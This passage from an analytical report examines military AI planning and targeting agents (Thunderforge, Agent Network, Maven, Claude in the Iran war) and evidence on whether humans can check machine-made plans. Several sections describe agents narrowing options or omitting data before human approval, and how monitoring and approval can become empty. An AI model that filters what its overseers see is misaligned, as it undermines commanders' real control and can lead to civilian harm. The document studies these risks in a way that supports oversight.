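Thunderforge is the US programme closest to joint planning as doctrine describes it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US military buy commercial technology, announced the prototype contract on 5 March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, Scale AI leads the work and supplies the agents. Microsoft provides language models, and the defence company Anduril provides its Lattice software, which shares data between systems. The unit wanted tools that could:

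- summarise large volumes of planning material and pick out patterns
- draft operation plans, concept plans and operations orders
- wargame courses of action and compare their advantages and risks

Indo-Pacific Command (now Pacific Command) and European Command were to be the first to use Thunderforge, for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. If it worked, other combatant commands would get it too. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* adds that the system would handle several levels of classified information and that Scale AI promised to keep it "always under human oversight".

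The 2025 trials covered only part of this list. In May 2025, Bob Stephenson, the Pacific headquarters' director of requirements and resources, said staff were about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. At the time, they were using language models to assess courses of action, which Stephenson called "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare" in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

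An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes a tabletop test held that June and calls the project early-stage. In this version, several agents criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of different domains and look for weaknesses that planners missed. This job is more modest than writing the plan and probably safer, because a bad criticism wastes some of the staff's time, while a bad plan can mislead them. Bryce Goodman, who led the programme, warned that a language model might write a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A validator that checks routes against a map would catch that mistake.

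By March 2026 the Pacific headquarters had used AI throughout its staff for more than a year, but its agents were unfinished. Stephenson gave the example of moving a ship into position to launch a missile, which requires staff to know whether the ship has enough fuel, where it will refuel and reload afterwards, and whether the launcher and the weapon work. Each answer affects the others, so the command was "trying to use AI to create agentic workflows", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). It had also just lost Claude because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and was hurrying to make its tools work with any model. Replacing a planning agent's model should mean retesting the agent, because different models have behaved very differently in the same simulated crisis.

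Most later information about Thunderforge comes from Scale AI, and it is inconsistent. *The Agentic Coalition*, the company's July 2026 paper for European readers, describes agentic systems as "already working in U.S. combatant commands" but later describes the newest planning agents as "under development and testing". On its website, Scale AI uses the future tense for the most ambitious function, saying that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight". In October 2026, *Media Monitor* reported that both commands were using the technology for mission planning and simulation, but its text closely follows Scale AI's marketing.

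This evidence shows at most that two commands have tried Thunderforge and are still developing it. They may have gone further on classified networks, but nobody has publicly identified a real operation that used one of its plans, or published the 36% test that the company advertises.

The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes a trial of COA-GPT in an Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The planning tool was first tested in the computer game StarCraft II. The Army still calls it a "scientific platform", which suggests that it remains a research project.

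### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The contractors are Palantir, which builds Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and said its existing programmes would continue (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

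According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This clearly rules out an agent that launches an attack, but it is less clear about selection. Agents that choose which options to show also decide what the commander won't examine, as with the ranked radar contacts in the Brazilian design. The announcement doesn't explain how the agents narrow the list or whether a commander can see what they discarded.

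The project's stage is also unclear. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the same release mostly describes what the system will do. The release says testing and evaluation will take place "throughout development and fielding" and mentions no completed operation or test result.

Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to a House subcommittee in May, describes two other projects that show what the commands want from agents. The office was helping the Pacific headquarters build a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for supply and its risks. It was also developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command to support decisions and automate staff processes. Stanley called this a "next step" after the office and the command had built a shared command-and-control display from Maven. Both projects are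 closer to joint planning than a tool that finds targets, but the testimony gives no results for either.

According to the same testimony, staff had deployed over 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Stanley's examples were agents that search the US Code and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Many of these agents may be similar office assistants, so the figure doesn't show how many help plan operations.

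*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a Defense One article, cites an unnamed defence intelligence security official who wasn't part of Agent Network and who said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. One anonymous official can't speak for the whole department, but the concern seems reasonable for any headquarters that lets each section write its own tools.

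### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System has the strongest record of operational use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone video for objects of interest. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how a typical targeting task now works:

1. Maven puts drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
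2. Computer-vision models draw a box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and selects a target.
4. A recommendation program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

Officials use "course of action" narrowly here, as in the DASH experiments, to mean the fourth step's pairing of a weapon with a target. The last step puts the recommendation and the order to attack in one program. An officer still has to give the order, but the recommendation passes through fewer people and documents before force is used than in the planning process NATO describes.

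Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known test. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, reports that the White House also put the number above 13,000, over the first 38 days. That averages about 340 targets a day, well below the 1,000 or more that CSIS gives for the first 24 hours.

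Maven may well have made this pace possible, but these totals don't show how much it contributed. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the number of targets a force can strike also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has and how many targets its staff prepared before the war. Stanley's two claims about speed don't match. Stanley testified that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". The first may refer to handling one target and the second to coordinating many, but Stanley doesn't define either measure.

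Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, confirmed in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* opens by quoting a post on X in which Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. This is an official description of the policy, and it doesn't show how long people spent on each decision or how often they rejected a recommendation.

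The evidence about Claude is less direct. CSIS reports that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions, and cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in Iran. A commentary by Kane and Chaudhry (2026), *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, presents that use as fact. Stanley's testimony credits Maven but does not mention Claude.

According to Klare, officers can ask the combined system for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders to target, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, it can read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Central Command may not have used all of these functions.

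Only one reported use comes close to scenario generation. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the military was also using Claude to "simulate battlefield scenarios". It gives no example, so the scenarios could have been anything from a month of fighting to the likely effects of one strike. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic functions, but CSIS doesn't report how any command has used this function. The war is therefore good evidence that armed forces will rely on AI for targeting at scale, but weak evidence about AI-written campaign plans.

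### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed over 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare. The school had once been part of a military base. A preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps did not show that the site had long since been converted to civilian use.

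AI's involvement is less certain. Klare's account of the assessment includes the claim that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but Klare also writes that AI's role is unclear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attributes the error to faulty historical data, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped with tracking, modelling or choosing the weapon for this target. The assessment was still preliminary when Klare wrote in May 2026, and these accounts don't establish how the school got onto the list.

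RUSI classes the strike as a human error rather than a machine error, and argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for it. That is a sensible rule about responsibility, but the distinction between human and machine error is less helpful for explaining what went wrong, because software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a barracks. The faster a system works through old records, the more targets it can produce before anyone checks them against recent images.

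Planning agents would have the same weakness. An agent using that map might plan to house troops in the school or send an ammunition convoy past it.

Maven can also make its own mistakes. The Brennan Center cites reports from 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. The algorithms have probably improved since. Those figures concern image recognition, so they don't measure how well a language model handles a target list or a plan.

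### Planning support at Transportation Command

The best public example of AI supporting wartime planning comes from Transportation Command, which moves US troops and cargo around the world. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that General Randall Reed, who leads the command, said information technology and "smart" systems gave different commands a common picture and helped speed up "the development of options and decisions". During the war, Transportation Command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and ports and spread its fuel across more storage sites. Reed didn't say that AI had chosen those routes or sites.

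Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, gave more detail in Vincent (2026), *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. When the campaign began, the command moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building to the floor of its operations centre. Operators brought them problems, and Samuelson wanted a first working version within 24 hours. The team built about 33 apps inside Maven in the first two weeks, and some are still in use.

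One tool read the State Department cables reaching the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as reports about access to bases or limits on flying over a country. People previously had to sift through hundreds of pages. These reports matter for cross-border planning because planners can't use the shortest route if it crosses a country that has closed its airspace. The interview doesn't include the number of important cables the tool missed, which would be a useful measure because a missed cable could still leave planners with an illegal route.

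Another tool reviewed 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows. Each morning, Reed could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said a team of about four or five people had previously needed hours to prepare such a summary. If five people each spent two hours on it, the tool would save ten hours of work a day, minus any time people spend checking its output.

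These apps appear to do less than a full planning agent. They monitor data, summarise it and answer questions, while people decide what to do with the results. They also avoid several problems of more ambitious systems. For example, staff can check a summary that mentions a late aircraft against the command's own records, but no record shows whether a proposed campaign would have worked.

### Army agents that can act

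The US Army is preparing agents to act in cyberspace as well as advise. Its cyber command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for tasks such as analysing data and networks. The agents start in a sandbox, a test network isolated from the real one. The DefenseScoop article *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that some have since moved onto the Army's live network, where people check their work and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's leader, said in October that none had "strayed" so far. The command plans to loosen the restrictions in steps as the agents learn.

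A separate pilot, Project Griffin, would give agents more freedom. Another DefenseScoop article, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), describes a system that would detect attacks and carry out defensive actions automatically. The Army wants a complete record of every action, adjustable confidence levels that determine how strongly the system may respond, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, and an undo function. In mid-October the Army was about to name two companies to build the system, so Griffin was at an earlier stage than Task Force Lexington.

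An undo function makes sense for many cyber defences, because an administrator can often reconnect a computer that an agent wrongly disconnected. The harm is harder to undo if the computer was directing a convoy at the time, and an air strike cannot be undone. Success in defending networks would therefore be a poor argument for giving planning agents the same freedom over forces in other domains.

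### Evidence from other countries

Outside the United States, the public evidence is much thinner and mostly concerns trials, purchases or shared data.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) calls it an experiment to test whether people and language models can work together across all parts of a wargame. Some NATO allies use Maven, according to CSIS. One of its functions uses a language model to help staff search the rules on releasing intelligence to partners and process their requests. This could help with an obstacle to coalition planning, though CSIS takes its description of the function from Palantir's documentation rather than from users.

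**United Kingdom.** The best-documented British evidence is still the 2024 trial with two former planners. RUSI lists the UK among countries that use AI to modernise targeting, but gives no details. In *The Agentic Coalition*, Scale AI says that few of the generative AI tools tried by European defence ministries have become operational systems. The company wants to sell a replacement, so it has a reason to emphasise their failure, but its claim is consistent with the shortage of published examples.

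**Ukraine.** Stanley describes two systems built with European Command to coordinate help for Ukraine. Project Koravai is a shared register for synchronising weapons, training, supplies and other assistance. Sky Blue Environment gives the United States, NATO and the European Union a common digital workspace for the same effort. Both coordinate work across many countries, but Stanley doesn't say that agents plan it. The Brennan Center lists Ukraine among the places where militaries have used Maven, but doesn't say who used it or for what.

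**China.** A report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted by Defense One in 2025, found that Chinese companies were developing AI for decision-making and combat simulation. Some had already sold products to parts of the People's Liberation Army. Together with the Chinese planning research described earlier, this shows serious interest, but not whether any Chinese headquarters uses agents to plan operations or how well they would work.

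### Limits of the evidence

Secrecy explains part of the gap. The first Thunderforge announcements didn't disclose the amount of government funding, and much of what outsiders know about Maven's language tools comes from unpublished company documents. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy that knew which data an agent relied on could try to corrupt that data. But secrecy also often prevents the people who know most about the failures from discussing them.

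Officials tend to disclose information that favours the systems. Stanley told Congress how many targets were struck, but not how many recommended targets officers rejected or later found to be wrong. Samuelson described two useful apps in detail and said that only some of the dozens of prototypes are still in use. The two successes can't show how often a new tool helped, though discarding most prototypes may be a good way to develop software.

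The sellers also have a large financial interest. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. CSIS estimated that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the user base has doubled every six months, while Stanley's figure in May 2026 was "over 50 thousand". The two figures may be based on different definitions of a user, but the gap is a reason to prefer official counts to a supplier's growth rates. Officials aren't neutral either, because Stanley was asking Congress to support a much larger programme.

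The lack of a comparison group is the hardest gap to fill, because nobody can rerun the Iran campaign without Maven. Smaller tasks would be easier to test. For example, on a few randomly chosen days, Transportation Command could have staff write the morning summary without the tool while the tool writes its own, then compare both with the movement records.

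## Evidence on whether people can check machine-made plans

Officials and suppliers often respond to concerns about planning agents by saying that a person approves the plans. That approval is only useful if the person rejects flawed plans and approves sound ones. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice from a machine, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

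Both mistakes can kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an answer, which could be wrong, and participants could change their own. The last three rows cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide.

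| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing in the practice rounds. The estimate adjusts for this difference in skill, but not for the three years between the public's survey in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025.

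Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, which probably overstates the problem. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 easier trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. They counted 516. The 44% therefore seems to include many cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

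Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because chance determined whether the advice was right. People could also agree more often with a planning tool because it is called "tested", even on tasks that the tests never covered.

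A larger experiment found more distrust of software than deference to it. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers tested a replica of a real military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

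These results measure willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a bad recommendation. Extra detail could also help or harm. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, cites studies in which explanations made people accept more advice whether or not it was correct. Showing people the sources, by contrast, could help them match their trust to the system's accuracy.

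In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an AI would produce, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. Planners usually can't check a claim this directly, for example when they read that a port can unload 200 vehicles a day.

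These studies give little support to the fear that military personnel will approve whatever a machine suggests, but they tested single images or strikes, not plans written by language models. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges about AI for strategic decisions, but measured their trust rather than how many errors they caught. Better tools may also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

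### Experiments on checking an agent's work

The closest evidence on language-model agents comes from civilian tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either a standard log of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

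| | Standard log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The third row isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its averages. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the new display mainly made them more confident in their mistakes. The sample is small, so a larger study might find some improvement in accuracy.

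An earlier experiment by the same team compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In another task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's aquarium ticket, and in six runs it used an estimate instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right total. A planning agent that can't find a port's capacity could guess in the same way.

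People also have trouble with plans they see before an agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit cards. Participants fixed some bad plans and some mistakes in execution. But they also trusted agents that were wrong because the plans looked plausible, found supervision mentally demanding, and in some tasks made the plan worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, found that reviewers were generally less accurate on drafts with planted errors than on drafts without them.

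The web experiment gives a rough idea of how reliable approved plans might be. Suppose 30 of a tool's 100 plans are flawed, and reviewers miss 11 of every 24 flawed plans but never reject a sound one. They would approve the 70 sound plans and about 14 flawed ones. About 16% of the approved plans would be flawed, down from 30% before review. Military planners might do better because they know their subject, or worse because a plan is harder to check than a ticket price.

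### Why plans are harder to check than single answers

The errors can be subtle, such as the wrong choice of sensor in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know how the sensor works, check the forecast and realise that the two are connected.

Few people know all five domains well enough to do this for a whole joint plan. A naval officer may spot an impossible docking time but accept a satellite schedule that a space officer would question. Dividing the plan among five specialists helps catch errors within each domain, but somebody still has to check how the parts fit together, as in the island evacuation described earlier.

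Summaries make a long plan easier to read but can leave out evidence a reviewer needs. If an agent finds two estimates of a bridge's strength and uses the higher one, the briefing may include only that number. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that full logs overwhelmed people, while summaries of the main steps could hide mistakes in how the agent carried them out. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps usually omits.

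Unusual plans are also hard to judge. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand. If reviewers reject everything unfamiliar, they will lose the unexpected options that supporters hope agents will find, but they aren't really checking a plan if they assume the agent knows better.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which experienced planners look for errors planted in a language model's multi-domain plan. Without such a test, an armed force can't know how many errors its approval step removes. The human participants in DASH-3 scored low on writing plans, but that score doesn't show how well they could recognise bad ones.

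### How checking time changes the result

Breaking Defense reported that in DASH-2, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. If people need more than about 95 seconds to check each of the ten plans, generating and checking them all takes longer than writing three by hand.

The Air Force hasn't published how long a proper check takes. If each check took 230 seconds, roughly the average for a web answer in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person checking all ten plans would take more than twice as long as the human method took.

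| Plans checked | Longest check that still saves time | Total at 230 seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 95 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Top five | 190 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Top three | 317 seconds | 12 minutes |

This comparison is slightly unfair to the tool, because people's plans need checking too. If someone spends the same time checking each of the three human plans, the limit for checking each of the ten machine plans rises from 95 to 136 seconds (952 ÷ 7). The tool also produces more options. People would need about 53 minutes to produce ten plans at their rate, so the tool would still be faster for a commander who needed ten, although doctrine usually calls for only a few.

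Having five people check two plans each would shorten the wait to under eight minutes, but the total work would still be 38 minutes and nobody would have compared all ten plans. A headquarters that uses agents to shrink its staff may not have five people available. The team with agents in the staff college experiment had only two.

Checking only the top three plans saves about four minutes if the tool ranks the plans well. Suppose three of the ten plans rely on a camera that can't see through the forecast cloud. The tool ignores cloud and ranks these plans highest because the aircraft carrying the camera is closest to the target. The shortlist then contains none of the seven sound plans. A careful reviewer would reject all three and use up the time saved by checking others. A less careful reviewer would approve a flawed plan without seeing the better options.

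A ranking tends to favour plans whose faults the tool can't detect, because those faults don't lower their scores. A shortlist is safer if the ranking uses information that the plan generator didn't have, or if the reviewer also checks a few low-ranked plans. The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Some DASH-2 tools produced thousands in an hour, more than any staff could read.

### Decisions an agent makes before the approval

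Even a careful check of the final plan may come too late, according to Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, discusses language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage a fight. The argument has four steps:

1. The outcome of a strike depends mainly on the purpose of the operation and on the data about possible targets and weapons.
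2. An agent takes over much of the initiative in handling that data. It decides which sensor to use next, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person.
3. It also takes over interpretation. It divides the commander's goal into smaller goals, reconciles conflicting reports and uses its memory of past events to judge new ones.
4. Human judgment must help explain why the outcome happened. If an agent has already shaped both the purpose and the data, a person's final approval explains very little.

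Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission best explains why an innocent person was charged.

Something similar could happen in planning. Suppose a commander asks for a landing plan with "acceptable risk". The agent takes this to mean losses below 5%, rules out the northern port because of an old report of mines, and writes three plans that use the southern port. The commander compares them carefully and picks the best. But the agent has already made the most important choice, which port to use, and nothing in the three plans shows that the northern port was an option.

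One reply is that people can still set the goals, inspect the sources and reject every option. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, US Army doctrine has the commander frame the problem, define the end state and accept the risk, while the staff prepares estimates and compares options. The article proposes limiting AI to the staff's work. A commander who defined "acceptable" as a number and asked why no plan used the northern port would keep much of the judgment that Davidovic fears losing.

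Davidovic doubts that people can supervise these agents in real time, because the agents process too much data and keep reinterpreting their instructions. Another AI would have to monitor the agents, and people would then be checking that AI. This objection is strongest in a fight where seconds matter. A staff with a day to plan has time to trace an important assumption back to its source, if the agent recorded what it discarded and someone reads that record.

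Human staffs also filter what commanders see, since no commander reads every intelligence report. In Davidovic's example, a human officer withholds the video. The fair comparison is therefore between an agent's filtering and a staff's. Staff officers can object without being asked, and several sections work from different sources, so one may notice what another left out. A single agent used in many headquarters could repeat the same omission in all of them. But software can log every report it sets aside, which people rarely do. No published test seems to have measured whether agents or staffs more often drop a report that would have changed the decision.

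Davidovic's conclusion applies to only some agents, mainly those that combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake. It fits an agent that chooses the facts behind a strike much better than it fits one that formats an approved schedule. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, places working practices on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more room for machine agency. That seems more accurate than treating every approval as either meaningful or empty. But Davidovic is right that a signature can be "window-dressing" if the person who signs has no practical way to find out what the agent excluded.

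### Loss of planning skill

People may also become worse at checking agents' work the longer they rely on them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening with AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people asked repeatedly for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and became distant from the code they had to review.

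*Waypoint* cites evidence that as reviewers saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments. The reviewers may have become less attentive, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. A researcher would need to count the errors the reviewers missed to tell these explanations apart.

The risk is probably greatest for planners early in their careers. An officer learns how long it takes to unload a ship partly by getting the estimate wrong in exercises. Someone who has always received the estimate from an agent may not notice when it is off by half. Today's senior officers learned to plan without agents, so experiments that test these officers may overstate how well the next generation will catch mistakes.

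Ethical judgment may fade in the same way. Dobos and colleagues describe the worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who often leave hard choices to software lose practice at weighing them. In planning, this matters most when a commander judges whether a course of action is acceptable. The idea is plausible but mostly theoretical, and their experiment with cadets didn't follow them over time.

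No public study has followed military planners through months of using agents and then tested them without the agents. A staff college could do this over a school year by having half its students plan with agents and half without, then asking all of them to find, without help from agents, the faults in the same plan.

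## What law, policy and suppliers' terms require

The law of war places duties on the people who plan an attack as well as those who order it, though it doesn't prescribe how a headquarters writes its plans. Both groups keep those duties when an agent does part of the work. Most of the newer rules on military AI were written for weapons, and several don't cover software that only makes recommendations.

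| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it reach an agent that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States and individuals | Yes, through the people who use the agent |
| Treaty duty to review new weapons | States that joined the treaty | Disputed |
| US policy on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | The Pentagon | Probably only if the agent is part of a weapon system |
| US memorandum on national security AI (NSPM-11) | US military and intelligence agencies | Yes |
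| NATO and British AI principles | NATO members; the British defence ministry | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons rules planned in Geneva | Undecided | Probably not |
| A supplier's terms | The parties to the contract | Only if the wording covers planning |

### Duties of people who plan attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law. There are three of them:

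- **Distinction:** Forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. A port crane can become a military objective while it unloads tanks, so the answer depends on current facts.
- **Proportionality:** Forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

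The treaty gives the duty to verify to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That includes staff officers as well as the commander, but not the agent, which can't sign a treaty or stand trial. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime. Criminal courts usually require proof of intent or knowledge, though some accept recklessness. An officer who relied in good faith on an agent's outdated map may therefore have committed no crime, but the state still broke the law if nobody took a feasible step to check the map.

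When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it said that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and that commanders must judge by the information reasonably available to them. Software can raise that standard. If an agent can compare a target with a year of satellite images in a minute, a check that no staff could have done by hand becomes feasible. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse when a headquarters has set its own tools to produce options faster than anyone can read them.

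A less familiar rule matters more for courses of action. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose a commander wants to delay an armoured brigade for two days, and could do so by destroying either a bridge in a town or a rail junction outside it. The agent leaves out the junction because an old record lists it as already destroyed, then presents three ways to attack the bridge. Each may look proportionate, but the commander can't compare the bridge with the junction, as the law requires. The problem Davidovic raised, that an agent makes choices before the approval, is therefore also a legal one.

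Proportionality is hard to delegate to software for a different reason. Lawyers have no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and they ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Planning software that ranks options by a weighted score in effect applies such a formula, and it gives civilian lives no weight if the score leaves out civilian harm. Software can still help by estimating how many people are likely to be in a building at a given hour, as long as the commander sees how uncertain the estimate is.

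Some legal duties apply even when a plan contains no attack. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas. An agent creates a legal problem if, for example, it proposes parking military fuel trucks beside an apartment block.

### Whether a planning agent needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The requirement clearly covers missiles, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers software that helps someone choose a missile's target.

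The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, reads the duty broadly. Its 2006 guide to these reviews covers all types of weapons and how forces will use them under their doctrine, tactics and operating procedures. On that reading, an agent that ranks targets could come under review because it changes how a force uses its weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems under Article 36.

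A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by legal experts at Harvard's invitation, defines "means of warfare" more narrowly, as weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attacks. An agent that schedules tankers would fall outside this definition, and perhaps so would one that drafts a whole campaign.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes a third position, arguing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some targeting agents under weapons rules, but not an agent that writes a landing plan, even though such a plan can influence which targets people later choose.

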